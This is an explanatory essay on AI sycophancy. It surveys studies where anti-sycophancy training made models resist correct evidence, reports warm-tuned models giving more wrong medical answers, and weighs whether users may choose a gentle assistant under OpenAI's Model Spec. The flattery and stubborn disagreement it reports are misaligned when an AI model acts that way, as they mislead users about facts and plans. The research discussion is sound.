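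The training made three of the four models less likely to give in without good reason on all four sets of questions. In nine of those 12 cases, it also made the model less responsive to evidence, though some of the losses were small. In the most striking case, a Llama model judging factual claims gave in to bare objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when it saw evidence. The fourth model, which had resisted pressure best before the training, gave in more afterward.

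Teaching both skills together helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two still did not improve together. Even before this training, all four models were on average 7 to 15 points less likely to accept evidence when the user presented it as their own view than when it appeared as a reference note.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy often fail to accept correct suggestions from users. In tests on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly, the user tentatively suggested the right answer, and the fine-tuned models accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

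Giving an assistant more room to reason may reduce the conflict. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a model's balance between wrongly giving in and rightly correcting itself depends on how much it can write before it answers. When the model could reason first, even an objection with no new information could prompt it to find its own mistake. Ma and colleagues studied small models, so their results may overstate the difficulty for assistants that reason at length, though those assistants may still face it.

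Tests of sycophancy can miss unwarranted disagreement. The main measure that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that argued with everyone would get a perfect score. But a user who is right and gets contradicted has good reason to give a low rating, and the reward model may learn from it to penalize disagreement in general. Sensible users would also start to discount the assistant's objections, including the correct ones.

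### Choosing a gentle assistant

Some people would not want even a perfectly calibrated critic. Someone learning to paint may want encouragement for the first few months. In research by Finkelstein and Fishbach, beginners pledged more money to an environmental cause after praise than after criticism. An adult who knowingly picks an encouraging assistant can allow for that, as people do with a kind friend. On this view, a company that forces candour on such a user replaces the user's preference with its own.

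The argument is strong for tone but weaker for conclusions. A user who asks for gentleness has not asked to be told that an unprofitable plan will work, and can't take into account a problem that the assistant never mentions. The choice may also harm other people. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation weakened people's prosocial intentions, which matters to a friend or partner they have quarreled with.

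The list in thezvi's post labels OpenAI's rule against sycophancy "user-level", which means a user can ask the assistant to set it aside. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that customisation and personalisation should never override principles above the lowest level, "guideline". If the rule is still user-level, a user may request flattery, but OpenAI should not introduce it through a friendly preset.

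That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained gave more wrong answers to medical questions, although nobody had asked them to trade accuracy for kindness. A company that offers a gentle setting could test the gentle and standard versions on the same factual questions and tell users if the answers differ.
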